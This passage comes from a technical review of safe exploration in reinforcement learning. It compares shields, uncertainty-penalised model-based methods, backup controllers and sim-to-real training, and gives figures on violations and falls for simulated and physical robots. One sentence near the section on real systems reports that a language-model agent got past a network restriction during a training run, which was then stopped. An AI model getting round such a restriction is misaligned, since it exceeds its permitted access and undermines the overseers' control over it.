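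A shield also restricts exploration, because it blocks any action it can't prove safe. If the best behaviour lies close to the limit and the shield's safe set is too small to include it, the agent may never find it, even though it is safe. The drone experiment suggests that the restriction can also speed up learning when most of the blocked states are useless for the task.

Yun and colleagues measured this in the lane task. With a hand-designed rescue policy, the certified set covered 23% of the region they examined, and the vehicle's sideways error was 0.97 metres. The learned rescue policy enlarged the set to 33% and reduced the error to 0.53 metres. Another method with a more restrictive safe set was equally safe, but its error was 1.75 metres, larger than that of the agent with a penalty of 1,000. A poorly designed shield can therefore reduce performance more than a heavy penalty does.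 Shields don't have to be this restrictive, though. When the rescue policy had three seconds instead of one to reach the certified region, its safe set covered 98% of the largest one possible at the vehicle's normal speed.

The most serious objection to a shield is that it needs a model, while an agent often learns by trial and error because nobody has a good one. Alshiekh et al. point out that the model can be coarse and need not contain probabilities, as long as it includes everything that could happen. For the tank, upper and lower limits on the flow of water are enough. Both Yun et al. and Vignola et al. accept that a guarantee requires prior knowledge.

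To set limits on what could happen in the first drone experiment, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the largest model error by starting the simulated drone in random states and giving it random commands. This test may miss the largest possible error, and on a real drone it could cause the crashes that the filter is supposed to prevent. For flights with a physical drone, they fitted the filter's model to data from flights without the filter.

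## Learned models and backup controllers

If a designer can't supply a model good enough for a shield, the agent can learn one from its own experience and test policies in it before acting on them. If a cautious policy already exists, it can also take over whenever the agent gets too close to danger, even if that policy does the task badly. Both approaches still rely on prior knowledge, but usually less than a shield requires.

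### Violations in prediction

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent uses recorded transitions to estimate where each action leads. It can then simulate a policy in this learned model, count the violations and reject an unsafe policy before trying it for real. With an exact model, the agent would never have to run an unsafe policy. But a learned model has errors, and a search for high reward with few predicted violations tends to pick policies whose violations the model underestimates.

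Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, responded by adding the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost. Their method, CAP, accepts a policy only if the predicted total of

c(s, a) + κu(s, a)

over an episode is within the budget d. Here u is the model's uncertainty about the outcome of an action, and κ is the weight on it. Suppose the budget is 10 wall contacts, and the model predicts 6 on an unfamiliar route with a total uncertainty of 3. With κ = 1 the inflated cost is 9, so the robot may take the route. With κ = 2 it is 12, and the robot has to choose another. A familiar route with the same 6 contacts but an uncertainty of 0.5 is acceptable at either setting. As the robot gathers data, uncertainty falls and more routes become available.

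For problems with S states and A actions, Ma and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy over K episodes stays within the budget if

u(s, a) = √((S/8n) ln(4KSA/δ)),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and κ is about as large as the highest total cost that any state could lead to. They call this a guarantee of zero violations, but it rules out only budget breaches.

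The proof requires a very large penalty. It uses u as an upper limit on the error in the model's probabilities, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. On a grid with 64 cells and four actions, with 30 episodes and δ = 0.05, u drops below 1 only after the agent has tried the same action in the same cell 107 times. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy at all that satisfies such an inflated budget. In practice they use a smaller penalty and adjust its weight after each episode:

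κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c − d)),

with α as a step size. This is the update rule of a Lagrangian multiplier, except that κ multiplies uncertainty instead of cost. It also has the same weakness, because κ rises only after the agent has gone over budget, and the proof doesn't cover it.

Ma and colleagues tested the adjusted version in 100 random grid worlds of 8 by 8 cells, training 30 successive policies in each. None of CAP's policies exceeded the budget, and the final reward was close to that of an agent that knew the true model. An agent without the uncertainty penalty also ended close to the best policy, but it had the most breaches during training. Fixed values of κ did worse than the adjusted one because a value high enough for one world was too low for another.

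Two harder tests had very different results. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had to keep its average speed below half that of an unconstrained expert. In Car-Racing, the agent saw only overhead images of the track, and the car was not allowed to skid at all. The table also includes two budget methods that don't learn a model, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS.

| Task | Method | Training episodes | Episodes over the limit | Final return |
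|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | CAP | 100 | 1.7 | 1,456 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 100 | 0 | 670 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 108 | 1,437 |
| Car-Racing | CAP | 200 | 93.3 | 21.7 |
| Car-Racing | PPO-Lagrangian | 200 | 101.3 | −3.2 |
| Car-Racing | FOCOPS | 200 | 172 | 16.2 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian had no violations in the first 100 episodes because it had not yet learned to run fast enough to exceed the limit. It needed ten times as much training to match CAP's return, and by then it had exceeded the limit in 108 episodes. In Car-Racing, CAP exceeded the limit in almost half of its episodes. PPO-Lagrangian did so only slightly more often, but its return was lower than that of a random policy.

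CAP starts with data from random actions. On HalfCheetah, these actions incur about a third of the permitted cost, but a randomly driven car skids on about 159 steps per episode.

### Must a penalised agent violate the rule?

CAP adds an uncertainty penalty to predicted costs, so in principle an agent can learn to avoid a violation it has never committed, provided the model predicts the cost correctly. The proof assumes that the cost of each action is known and allows only for errors in predicting the next state. If the agent must also learn a 0/1 cost, it still needs a first collision to learn from, as with an ordinary penalty. The uncertainty penalty can still keep it away from unfamiliar actions, but it discourages harmless ones as much as dangerous ones.

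This may explain the difference between the two tasks. HalfCheetah's cost grows with its speed, so the agent can measure it at safe speeds and extrapolate. A skid doesn't show up in the cost signal until it happens. Ma and colleagues also note that with a limit of zero, exploration always violates the constraint at first. But the tasks differ in other ways, including the use of images.

Prior knowledge can also go into the penalty. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for their simulated robots, such as not driving forwards when an obstacle is just ahead. When a robot enters a situation that a rule covers, their algorithm samples similar situations and checks what the robot's network would do in each. If the robot would drive forwards in 30 out of 100, the penalty is 0.3.

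The robot can therefore receive a penalty before it hits anything. If it does something unsafe that no rule covers, the algorithm adds a rule for the area around the state where this happened. Marchesini and colleagues report that robots trained this way visited significantly fewer unsafe states than robots trained with ordinary penalties or a Lagrangian multiplier.

Penalty methods must violate constraints during training only when nothing short of a violation can trigger the penalty or reveal the cost. A known cost function, a graded cost or written rules can take the place of the first violation, but the designer or the task has to supply them.

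### When a cautious policy takes over

Some systems already have a safe but mediocre policy, such as one that drives a robot slowly along a wide detour. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* describes SOOPER, a method that uses such a policy, called the *prior policy*, as a backup controller. The prior policy can come from offline data or from a simulator that doesn't quite match reality.

In each round of training, the agent first fits a model to all its data so far, including an estimate of the model's own uncertainty. It uses the model to train a task policy and then runs this policy in the real environment. Before each step, it predicts the cost of taking the proposed action once and following the prior policy from then on. The prediction is pessimistic, because it includes an extra charge wherever the model is uncertain. The agent carries out the action only if

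cost so far + predicted cost < d,

and otherwise the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose the budget d is 10 and the agent has already spent 6, ignoring discounting. If the predicted cost of taking the next action and then following the prior policy is 3, the total is 9 and the agent continues. If the prediction is 5, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over. It can do so without exceeding the budget because the agent's previous action had to pass the same test. If that test gave a total of 9.5, an immediate handover should also end at 9.5 or less on average.

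The same action can be acceptable early in an episode and unacceptable later, because the check depends on the cost accumulated so far. If that cost is only 2, an action with a predicted cost of 5 would pass. Recovery RL instead compares every action's estimated risk with the same fixed threshold throughout the episode.

The task policy also has to learn when to expect a takeover. A simulated episode therefore ends as soon as an action fails the test, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from there. If this estimate is 20 and the agent could earn 30 by staying in control, it learns to choose actions that pass. The method needs no multiplier, so it avoids the period when a policy exceeds the constraint limit because the multiplier is still rising. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. Data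 from these situations make the test less pessimistic, so more actions pass later.

### What SOOPER guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. This still allows violations up to the budget.

The proof assumes that the prior policy stays within the budget under every model plausible at the start, and that the environment's true behaviour always lies within the model's error margins. It also assumes that movements, rewards and costs vary smoothly, with known limits on how fast they change. Strictly speaking, a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a wall violates this smoothness assumption.

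The charge for uncertainty in the proof is again very large. Its weight is

C̄ × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m)β/σ,

where m is the number of state variables, σ is the size of the random disturbances, β sets the width of the error margins, and C̄ is at least the highest possible cost of one step. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 10, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the weight is about 8,200. A model uncertainty of just 0.001 then adds about 8 to the predicted cost of each step. An agent with a budget of 10 would hand over control almost at once and follow the prior policy until its model had become far more accurate. This resembles the earlier methods that begin by repeating a known safe policy. Under the proof's assumptions, SOOPER does eventually approach the best safe policy, and its total lost reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

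The experiments use a group of neural networks as the model and take their disagreement as the uncertainty, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. In five simulated tasks, the real environment differed from the simulator that produced the prior policy. SOOPER's highest measured cost during training, over five seeds, stayed within the budget on all five tasks. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that also kept within the budget. All methods started from the same prior policy. Each cost is an average over 128 episodes, so the results are good evidence that SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget, but little evidence about whether single episodes exceeded it.

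SOOPER also stayed within its budget on a task with image observations, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a marked range. CAP did worse in Car-Racing, but it started with random actions, while SOOPER started with a trained policy and a trained image encoder. SOOPER also stayed within its budget in a test where the prior policy was learned from 2 million recorded transitions, and while training on a physical race car, as the next section describes.

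### Enlarging a known safe region

Other methods model unknown parts of the environment with a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a function with an error margin that is narrow near measured points and wide elsewhere. Vignola and colleagues draw many possible versions of the environment from such a model, and the agent may run a policy only if the policy's cost stays within a slightly tightened budget in all of them. Only cautious policies qualify at first, but more qualify as new data rule out the more dangerous versions.

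Vignola and colleagues proved in 2026 that, with high probability, this method keeps every episode within the budget and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. The agent must start with enough knowledge to certify at least one policy as safe by some margin. It must also sample enough models that at least one is close to the true environment, and the number required rises exponentially with the number of state variables. If 66,000 samples are enough for four variables, eight variables require about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

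The region can also be a physical area. In Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, a robot starts in an area known to be safe and measures how dangerous its surroundings are. Suppose a rover must avoid slopes above 25 degrees and knows that the slope changes by at most 5 degrees per metre. If it measures 10 degrees, everything within 3 metres is safe. The rover can move to the edge of this area, measure again and extend it.

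On ice or sand, the rover may slide off course. Shinde and colleagues therefore add a place to the safe region only if the rover can reach it and return to the starting area without leaving safe ground, even when it slides. Their method requires known slide probabilities and a gradual measure of danger.

### Why takeovers bias learning

A backup controller that prevents falls can still interfere with learning. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated legged robots that learn to walk or run with PPO. A pretrained recovery policy takes over when a robot's height and tilt are too far from an upright pose, and returns control once the robot is back in the permitted range. This range widens as training continues.

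PPO makes an action more likely if good results follow it. Suppose a robot is tipping forwards and its policy proposes to push off harder, but the recovery policy plants a leg instead. The robot stays upright and earns a high reward. If the training data lists the push-off as the action taken, PPO makes it more likely, even though it would have caused a fall. Recording the planted leg causes a different problem, because PPO's update is designed for actions chosen by the policy in training.

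The standard correction, *importance sampling*, weights each recorded action by its likelihood under the learning policy divided by its likelihood under the policy that chose it. A deterministic recovery policy has no probability density over commands, so this ratio is undefined. Recovery RL avoids this problem because its critic treats the backup controller as part of the environment, but that approach doesn't carry over to PPO.

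SafeExplorer instead *masks* the steps where the recovery policy was in control. The basic update is

∇J = E[R × Σ ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)], summed only over steps where the agent was in control,

where R is the total reward of the episode, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the numbers that define the agent's policy. Leaving out the other steps causes no bias. The probability of an episode is a product of one factor for each action and one for each response of the environment. Its logarithm is a sum, and the recovery policy's terms have a derivative of zero because that policy doesn't change during training.

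In a 100-step episode with 20 steps under recovery, the update changes the probabilities of the 80 actions the agent chose. The takeover still affects the return R, so the agent learns whether its earlier actions led to a good or bad outcome. In practice, steps under recovery earn no reward during training, which gives the agent a reason to avoid them.

The update improves the combined performance of the agent and the recovery policy, but not necessarily that of the agent alone. Masking alone also wasn't enough, so Daneshmand and colleagues added a term that makes the agent imitate the recovery policy's actions in successful takeovers. On Ant, a four-legged robot whose recovery policy fails in about 9% of takeovers, the full method reached the chosen reward threshold with all ten seeds, while versions without the imitation term reached it with at most two.

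### Counting the falls behind the backup controller

The table gives the average number of falls over ten seeds. Training ran for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant, and for 16 million on Go1, a simulated version of a commercial four-legged robot. The last row also includes the falls that occurred while Daneshmand and colleagues trained the recovery policy.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
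|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, including recovery training | 183 | 18,589 | 6,299 |

SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO and earned similar or higher reward. But PPO had neither a backup controller nor a limit on falls. With a budget of 0.05 falls per episode, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah but earned almost 30% less reward. CPO also fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on Ant but earned less than half the reward. SafeExplorer clearly fell less often than both budget methods only on Go1, where CPO still fell in about 96% of episodes at the end of training.

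Training the recovery policies led to 168 falls on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on Go1. Counting all of these falls against a single run shrinks the reduction relative to PPO to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 times, and makes SafeExplorer's total on Ant about 22 times CPO's. Dividing them among the 40 runs that shared each recovery policy in this study raises the reductions to 200, 29 and 18 times. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that a designer can train the recovery policy in a simulator or a controlled rig, where falls do little harm. As with recorded violations, this accepts failures beforehand in exchange for fewer during training.

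In some tasks the backup controller also has to stay on after training, as a shield does. On Go1 it was still in control for about 5% of steps at the end.

### A weak backup controller

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested recovery policies of different quality on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that falls quickly and is hard to catch. They first collected 200 states in which the robot was losing its balance and would nearly always fall within about 20 steps. The *catch rate* is the share of these states from which a recovery policy keeps the robot from falling. They then trained the robot for 8 million steps with each policy, using ten seeds.

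| Recovery policy | Falls in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% catch rate | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% catch rate | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% catch rate | 115,608 | 30 |

The best recovery policy cut falls to about a quarter of the number with no backup controller, but it also reduced reward somewhat. The other two roughly tripled the number of falls, even though one of them saved the robot in 72% of the test states. Without a backup, the PPO robot learned to walk and fell about once every 210 steps on average. With the weaker recovery policies, it fell about once every 70 steps and learned almost nothing. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a similar cycle on Ant, where agents with an unreliable backup kept returning to unsafe states and never learned to avoid them.

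They recommend measuring the catch rate before training begins, because the reward a recovery policy earned in its own training did not predict how well it worked as a backup. The controller also has to take over in time, so a high catch rate isn't sufficient. When they doubled the main setting for how far the robot could stray before a takeover, falls with the 97% policy rose from 9,634 to 17,722, and doubling it again raised them to 29,984. An earlier version measured the distance from the upright pose poorly, and 61% of its falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never took over.

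## Training on robots and other real systems

A simulator can easily put a fallen robot back on its feet and continue. When a physical robot falls, somebody has to pick it up, check it and return it to the start, and may have to repair it first. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it knocks the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can collect more data.

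### What a violation costs

If a person needs two minutes to reset a robot after a fall, and one fall in 200 breaks a part that takes eight hours to replace, the average recovery time is 2 + 480/200 = 4.4 minutes per fall. At this rate, recovering from the 830 falls that Daneshmand and colleagues counted for SafeExplorer on the simulated Go1 would take 61 hours on a real robot. Recovering from PPO's 17,458 falls would take about 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. If one fall in 20 broke a part, the average recovery time would rise to 26 minutes, including 24 for repairs.

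Daneshmand and colleagues also count the falls up to the point where an agent first reaches a chosen level of reward and stays there. This count suits a real robot better than the total over a fixed number of steps, because a designer could stop training at that point.

Robots also wear out when nothing goes wrong. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) points out that every practice attempt takes robot time and human attention and adds wear. It notes that earlier methods are designed to limit human interventions but don't account for the time and wear of each attempt when selecting what the robot should practise next. A cautious method that halves collisions but needs four times as many attempts could therefore wear out a gearbox sooner.

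The harm from a violation also depends on what the rule forbids. In *GAINS* (2026), where robots learn with human help, a violation means leaving the workspace, moving too fast or colliding with the robot's own body. A robot can leave its workspace without hitting anything, so many of these violations may do no damage. The rule still matters because people may be nearby. Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, ended an episode whenever their robot arm broke a limit, partly to reduce wear and partly to protect people around it. The arm was not allowed to move faster than half a metre per second or press with more than 25 newtons.

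A designer can also make each violation less harmful instead of preventing it. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system for humanoid robots in which a protective policy takes over, to limit the damage, only when the system detects a fall the robot can no longer avoid. During training, the system models damage to individual components, since a fall on the head may be worse than one on the arm. The paper reports tests on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid.

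Language-model agents can also affect the outside world if they train with access to live computer systems. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a network restriction.

### The operator's time

In many robot experiments, a person watches the robot and takes over before it fails. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), one trained operator supervised every run and intervened when a failure was imminent but still avoidable, for example when the gripper began to release a plate in the wrong position. The operator controlled roughly 15–20% of the steps early in training and 0–3% near the end.

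These percentages understate the operator's work. An operator who controls the robot for 2% of the steps in an eight-hour run does so for less than ten minutes, but still has to watch for all eight hours. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this need for constant attention limits how long people can run such training and on how many robots, because operators get tired, react late and cost money.

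*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that letting the robot explore within safety boundaries often worked better than guiding it frequently, because the robot still had to try alternative actions in situations where it was uncertain. The paper recommends that the operator complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes, then let it explore by itself until time runs out. The operator should demonstrate the whole task again only after five failures in a row.

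Interventions also make violation counts hard to compare. If an operator prevents 30 collisions and five still happen, the log contains only five. A less dangerous agent with a less attentive operator might have 20. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning* addresses this by using the same operator and rule for every method, without telling the operator which method is training. *GAINS* excludes human help from its real-world evaluations by counting every episode with an intervention as a failure. During training, however, a successful rescue still lowers its violation rate, the share of episodes that end in a violation.

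Some robots can do their own resets. *Practice Is Not Free* cites a robot hand that trained for over 60 hours without human resets, because its tasks could reset one another. For instance, if one task ends with an object on the table, another can begin with picking it up. This saves labour only if the robot can undo what it has done, and it cannot repair a broken finger or retrieve an object that has rolled onto the floor.

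### Collisions counted on real robots

In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) counted collisions while training a real industrial arm to fit a metal ring onto a bolt and a peg into a pulley, with clearances of 0.2 and 0.05 millimetres. The arm had to touch the parts, so they counted a collision only when the contact force exceeded a limit.

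The arm had a built-in emergency stop, but triggering it interrupted the session until a person restarted the robot, so the researchers added a fail-safe with tighter limits. Like a shield, it checked before each movement that the arm could reach the commanded position without exceeding its speed limit. If not, the arm stayed where it was. The force limit, by contrast, ended the episode only after the collision, because they had no precise model of the contact between the parts.

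They tried two kinds of controller, and the agent adjusted the controller's settings as it learned. A parallel controller corrects position and force at the same time, and an admittance controller makes the arm yield to contact like a damped spring. The table gives the average number of collisions per training session for the version of each that performed best in simulation.

| Task | Where | Steps per session | Parallel | Admittance |
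|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, no collision penalty | simulation | 50,000 | 206 | 462 |
| Peg, with collision penalty | simulation | 50,000 | 121 | 300 |
| Ring on a bolt, with penalty | robot | 20,000 | 45 | 34 |
| Peg in a pulley, with penalty | robot | 20,000 | 26 | 4 |

At 20 decisions per second, 20,000 steps take about 17 minutes, so 45 collisions works out to one every 22 seconds of movement. The peg task had fewer collisions even though it required more precision. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to the pulley, whose centre gave way slightly and made contact less stiff. Each real-robot figure is an average of only two sessions, so the difference between 45 and 34 is weak evidence that one controller is safer.

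The simulated results are a rare test of how a fixed penalty affects violations during training. The penalty reduced collisions for all eight controllers tested, by 41% for the parallel controller in the table and 35% for the admittance controller. For another controller, collisions fell only from 457 to 451. Even without the penalty, the reward fell as contact force rose, so agents trained without it still had some incentive to press gently. The comparison was not run on the robot.

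Recovery RL combines a pretrained safety critic with a recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested it on the da Vinci Research Kit, an expensive, cable-driven surgical robot with delicate arms. Starting from either of two positions, the robot had to move an instrument tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. The agent's only input was small images from an overhead camera. A separate neural network used the robot's joint readings to detect collisions.

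The Recovery RL paper reports three runs each of Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method and an agent that ignored the constraint. It plots the successes and violations of every run but gives no totals. Recovery RL generally succeeded more often and committed fewer violations than the other two. The paper reports that Recovery RL traded successes against violations three times as efficiently as the next best method, measured by the same ratio as in the simulations. The agent that ignored the constraint made no progress from the harder starting position.

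Before this training began, the researchers staged collisions, as they had in their simulated navigation tasks. This produced 6,000 transitions, 649 of them with violations, all on the physical robot. Recovery RL and the Lagrangian method both learned from this data, but their violation counts exclude it. The experiment did not include a penalty method.

The critic remained the weak point. With the robot's settings, an inevitable collision should have triggered the recovery policy up to five steps ahead. Yet it was not active before any of the violations, so the critic must have underestimated the risk of the dangerous actions, even after hundreds of recorded examples.

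In another experiment on the same robot, the forbidden area was an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, with no physical obstacle in it. Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than the other two methods. Designers can use such a zone to test a method on real hardware without risking a collision at every violation, but the test leaves out the forces and deformations of real contact.

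### Learning around an existing controller

Cramer and colleagues studied a task that is hard to simulate accurately. A seven-joint robot arm had to polish a curved, 3D-printed bridge while pressing with a constant force of 5 newtons and moving at 5 centimetres per second. The arm already had a simple controller that followed a path through seven fixed points, but nobody had tuned its stiffness for the task.

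Their method, CHEQ, blends the command of this controller with the command of a learning agent:

command = (1 − λ) × controller's command + λ × agent's command.

Here λ is the agent's share of control and is unrelated to the Lagrangian multiplier. Suppose the controller would move the tool 4 millimetres forwards and the untrained agent would move it 6 millimetres backwards. With λ = 0.2, the tool still moves 2 millimetres forwards. A group of neural networks estimates the value of the agent's action, and λ rises from 0.2 towards 1 as their estimates agree more closely. The agent therefore has little influence in unfamiliar situations.

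The simulation experiments compared CHEQ with SAC (soft actor-critic), a standard algorithm that encourages random exploration. One SAC agent had no limits on speed, force, position or orientation. For a second SAC agent and for CHEQ, breaking a limit ended the episode and brought a penalty of 1, equal to the maximum reward for a single step. The simulated results are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Where | Failures in training | Result |
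|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without limits | simulation | over 6,000 | learned to polish |
| SAC with limits | simulation | plotted, no total | did not learn the task |
| CHEQ with limits | simulation | 56 | slightly better than SAC without limits |
| CHEQ with limits | robot | 5 | polished well after eight hours |

The figure of 6,000 includes only the first violation in each episode. Without limits, an episode continued after a violation, so the true total is higher. Cramer and colleagues describe CHEQ's reduction as three orders of magnitude, but going from 6,000 to 56 is a factor of about 107, or about two orders of magnitude.

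SAC with limits failed because random movements soon broke a limit, which ended the episode. In the first 300,000 steps, the agent covered less than half of the polishing path, so it had little chance to learn the rest. This doesn't show that a shield would also prevent learning, because a shield would have replaced the dangerous command and let the episode continue.

CHEQ succeeded under the same limits because the controller led the tool along the path from the start. The controller was untuned and was not a safety model, but it still provided substantial prior knowledge. CHEQ gives no guarantee, and a bad prior controller could lead the agent into violations.

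On the physical arm, the agent outperformed the untuned controller after 6,500 steps and polished well after 250,000. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps, so 250,000 steps took at least 1,666 episodes, and the five failures occurred in at most 0.3% of them. At 20 decisions per second, the movements alone would take about three and a half hours, so the eight hours of training probably include resets and pauses.

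The agent never took full control of the robot. After eight hours its share of control was around 0.2, so about four fifths of each command still came from the fixed controller. With further training, performance dropped each time the agent's share grew and recovered once the agent had adapted, but it didn't improve beyond the earlier level. The arm experiments did not include SAC, so the five failures there have no direct comparison. They also can't be compared with the 56 in simulation, because training lasted longer there and gave the agent more control.

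A complete policy can also serve as the existing controller. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports a hardware trial of SOOPER, which hands control to a cautious prior policy when predicted cost would exceed the budget. SOOPER had to drive a small remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, choosing an action 60 times per second. The steering, the throttle and the motion-capture system that located the car all had delays. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car.

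At each step in contact with a tyre, the cost was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a collision at twice the speed incurred four times the cost. This measure is closer to physical damage than a 0/1 cost, because a light touch adds very little. Leaving the arena incurred a cost of 1 per step.

Over five seeds, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and the final reward was about twice that of the prior policy. The paper plots the budget and the measured cost but gives neither as a number, so readers can't tell how many times the car hit a tyre. The trial shows that SOOPER can work on hardware. No other method was trained on the car, so the trial doesn't show whether SOOPER causes fewer collisions than a budget method would.

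In another trial, SOOPER's prior was a new, cautious policy trained only on recorded driving instead of in a simulator. To collect the recordings, the simulation-trained policy drove the real car for about ten minutes, which gave 25,000 transitions. The cost again stayed within the budget while the reward improved. Collecting the data took little time, but it required a policy that could already drive the car reasonably safely.

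### Committing the violations in simulation

The usual way to avoid damage is to train the agent in a simulator, where its constraint violations do no physical harm, and then transfer the policy to the robot. Simulators are also easy to reset. *Practice Is Not Free* cites OmniReset, which uses resets to start a simulated robot in as many different situations as possible. The resulting policies worked on a physical robot without further training, and the robot could retry after a failed attempt.

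The transferred policy's safety depends on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose a simulated robot moving at 0.4 metres per second can stop within 0.08 metres. To save time, it learns to start braking 0.09 metres from the wall, and it finishes training without collisions. If the real floor provides 20% less grip, the robot needs 0.10 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.13 metres per second, possibly in its first real episode.

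A common remedy, *domain randomization*, varies the simulator's physics during training. If the grip varies by up to 30% in either direction, the robot needs up to 0.114 metres to stop and might learn to brake 0.12 metres from the wall. This is enough for the real floor, but the robot now stops earlier than it has to. It would still hit the wall on a wet floor with half the grip, where it needs 0.16 metres. The designer has to know enough about the real conditions to choose a range that includes them.

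*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* uses a version of this approach, SPiDR, to train the prior policies for its simulated tests. SPiDR raises the cost of an action when the randomized simulators' predictions of the next state differ, so the prior policy avoids actions whose outcome depends heavily on unknown physics. This penalty resembles the uncertainty penalty in CAP, but it is based on variations that the designer chose, so it can't reflect uncertainty about anything the designer didn't vary.

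In CHEQ's simulations, the agent's share of control fluctuated sharply but harmlessly from step to step early in training. Cramer and colleagues realised that on the physical arm the same fluctuations would change the stiffness so quickly that the tool would chatter against its surroundings. The chatter also added noise to the force sensor data. They therefore averaged the uncertainty over ten steps and gave the agent control more slowly.

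The hardware differed from the simulation in other ways. The simulated controller made 50 decisions per second, but the real one could make only 20 because communication and computation took time. The real force sensor drifted, and its noise depended on how the arm moved. Cramer and colleagues argue that simulating contact well enough for such tasks is often impractical, which sometimes makes training directly on the robot unavoidable.

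Training can also combine simulation with the real system. The race car's prior policy was trained in simulation, where collisions do no damage, and SOOPER then improved it on the real car with a safeguard in place. The simulator can be less accurate than direct transfer requires, because the prior policy only has to be safe in the real world, not good at the task. If the simulator is too inaccurate to produce a safe prior policy, the safeguard also fails, because it hands control to that policy.

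Researchers have mostly used simulation to test how large a mismatch this approach can tolerate. In one test, the race car's prior policy was trained with a model that ignored how the tyres interact with the ground, and was then used in a model that included it. In another, random disturbances changed each command by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the prior policies had been trained without any. SOOPER stayed within its budget in both tests. But the researchers chose these mismatches, and a real robot can differ from its simulator in ways that no one has modelled.
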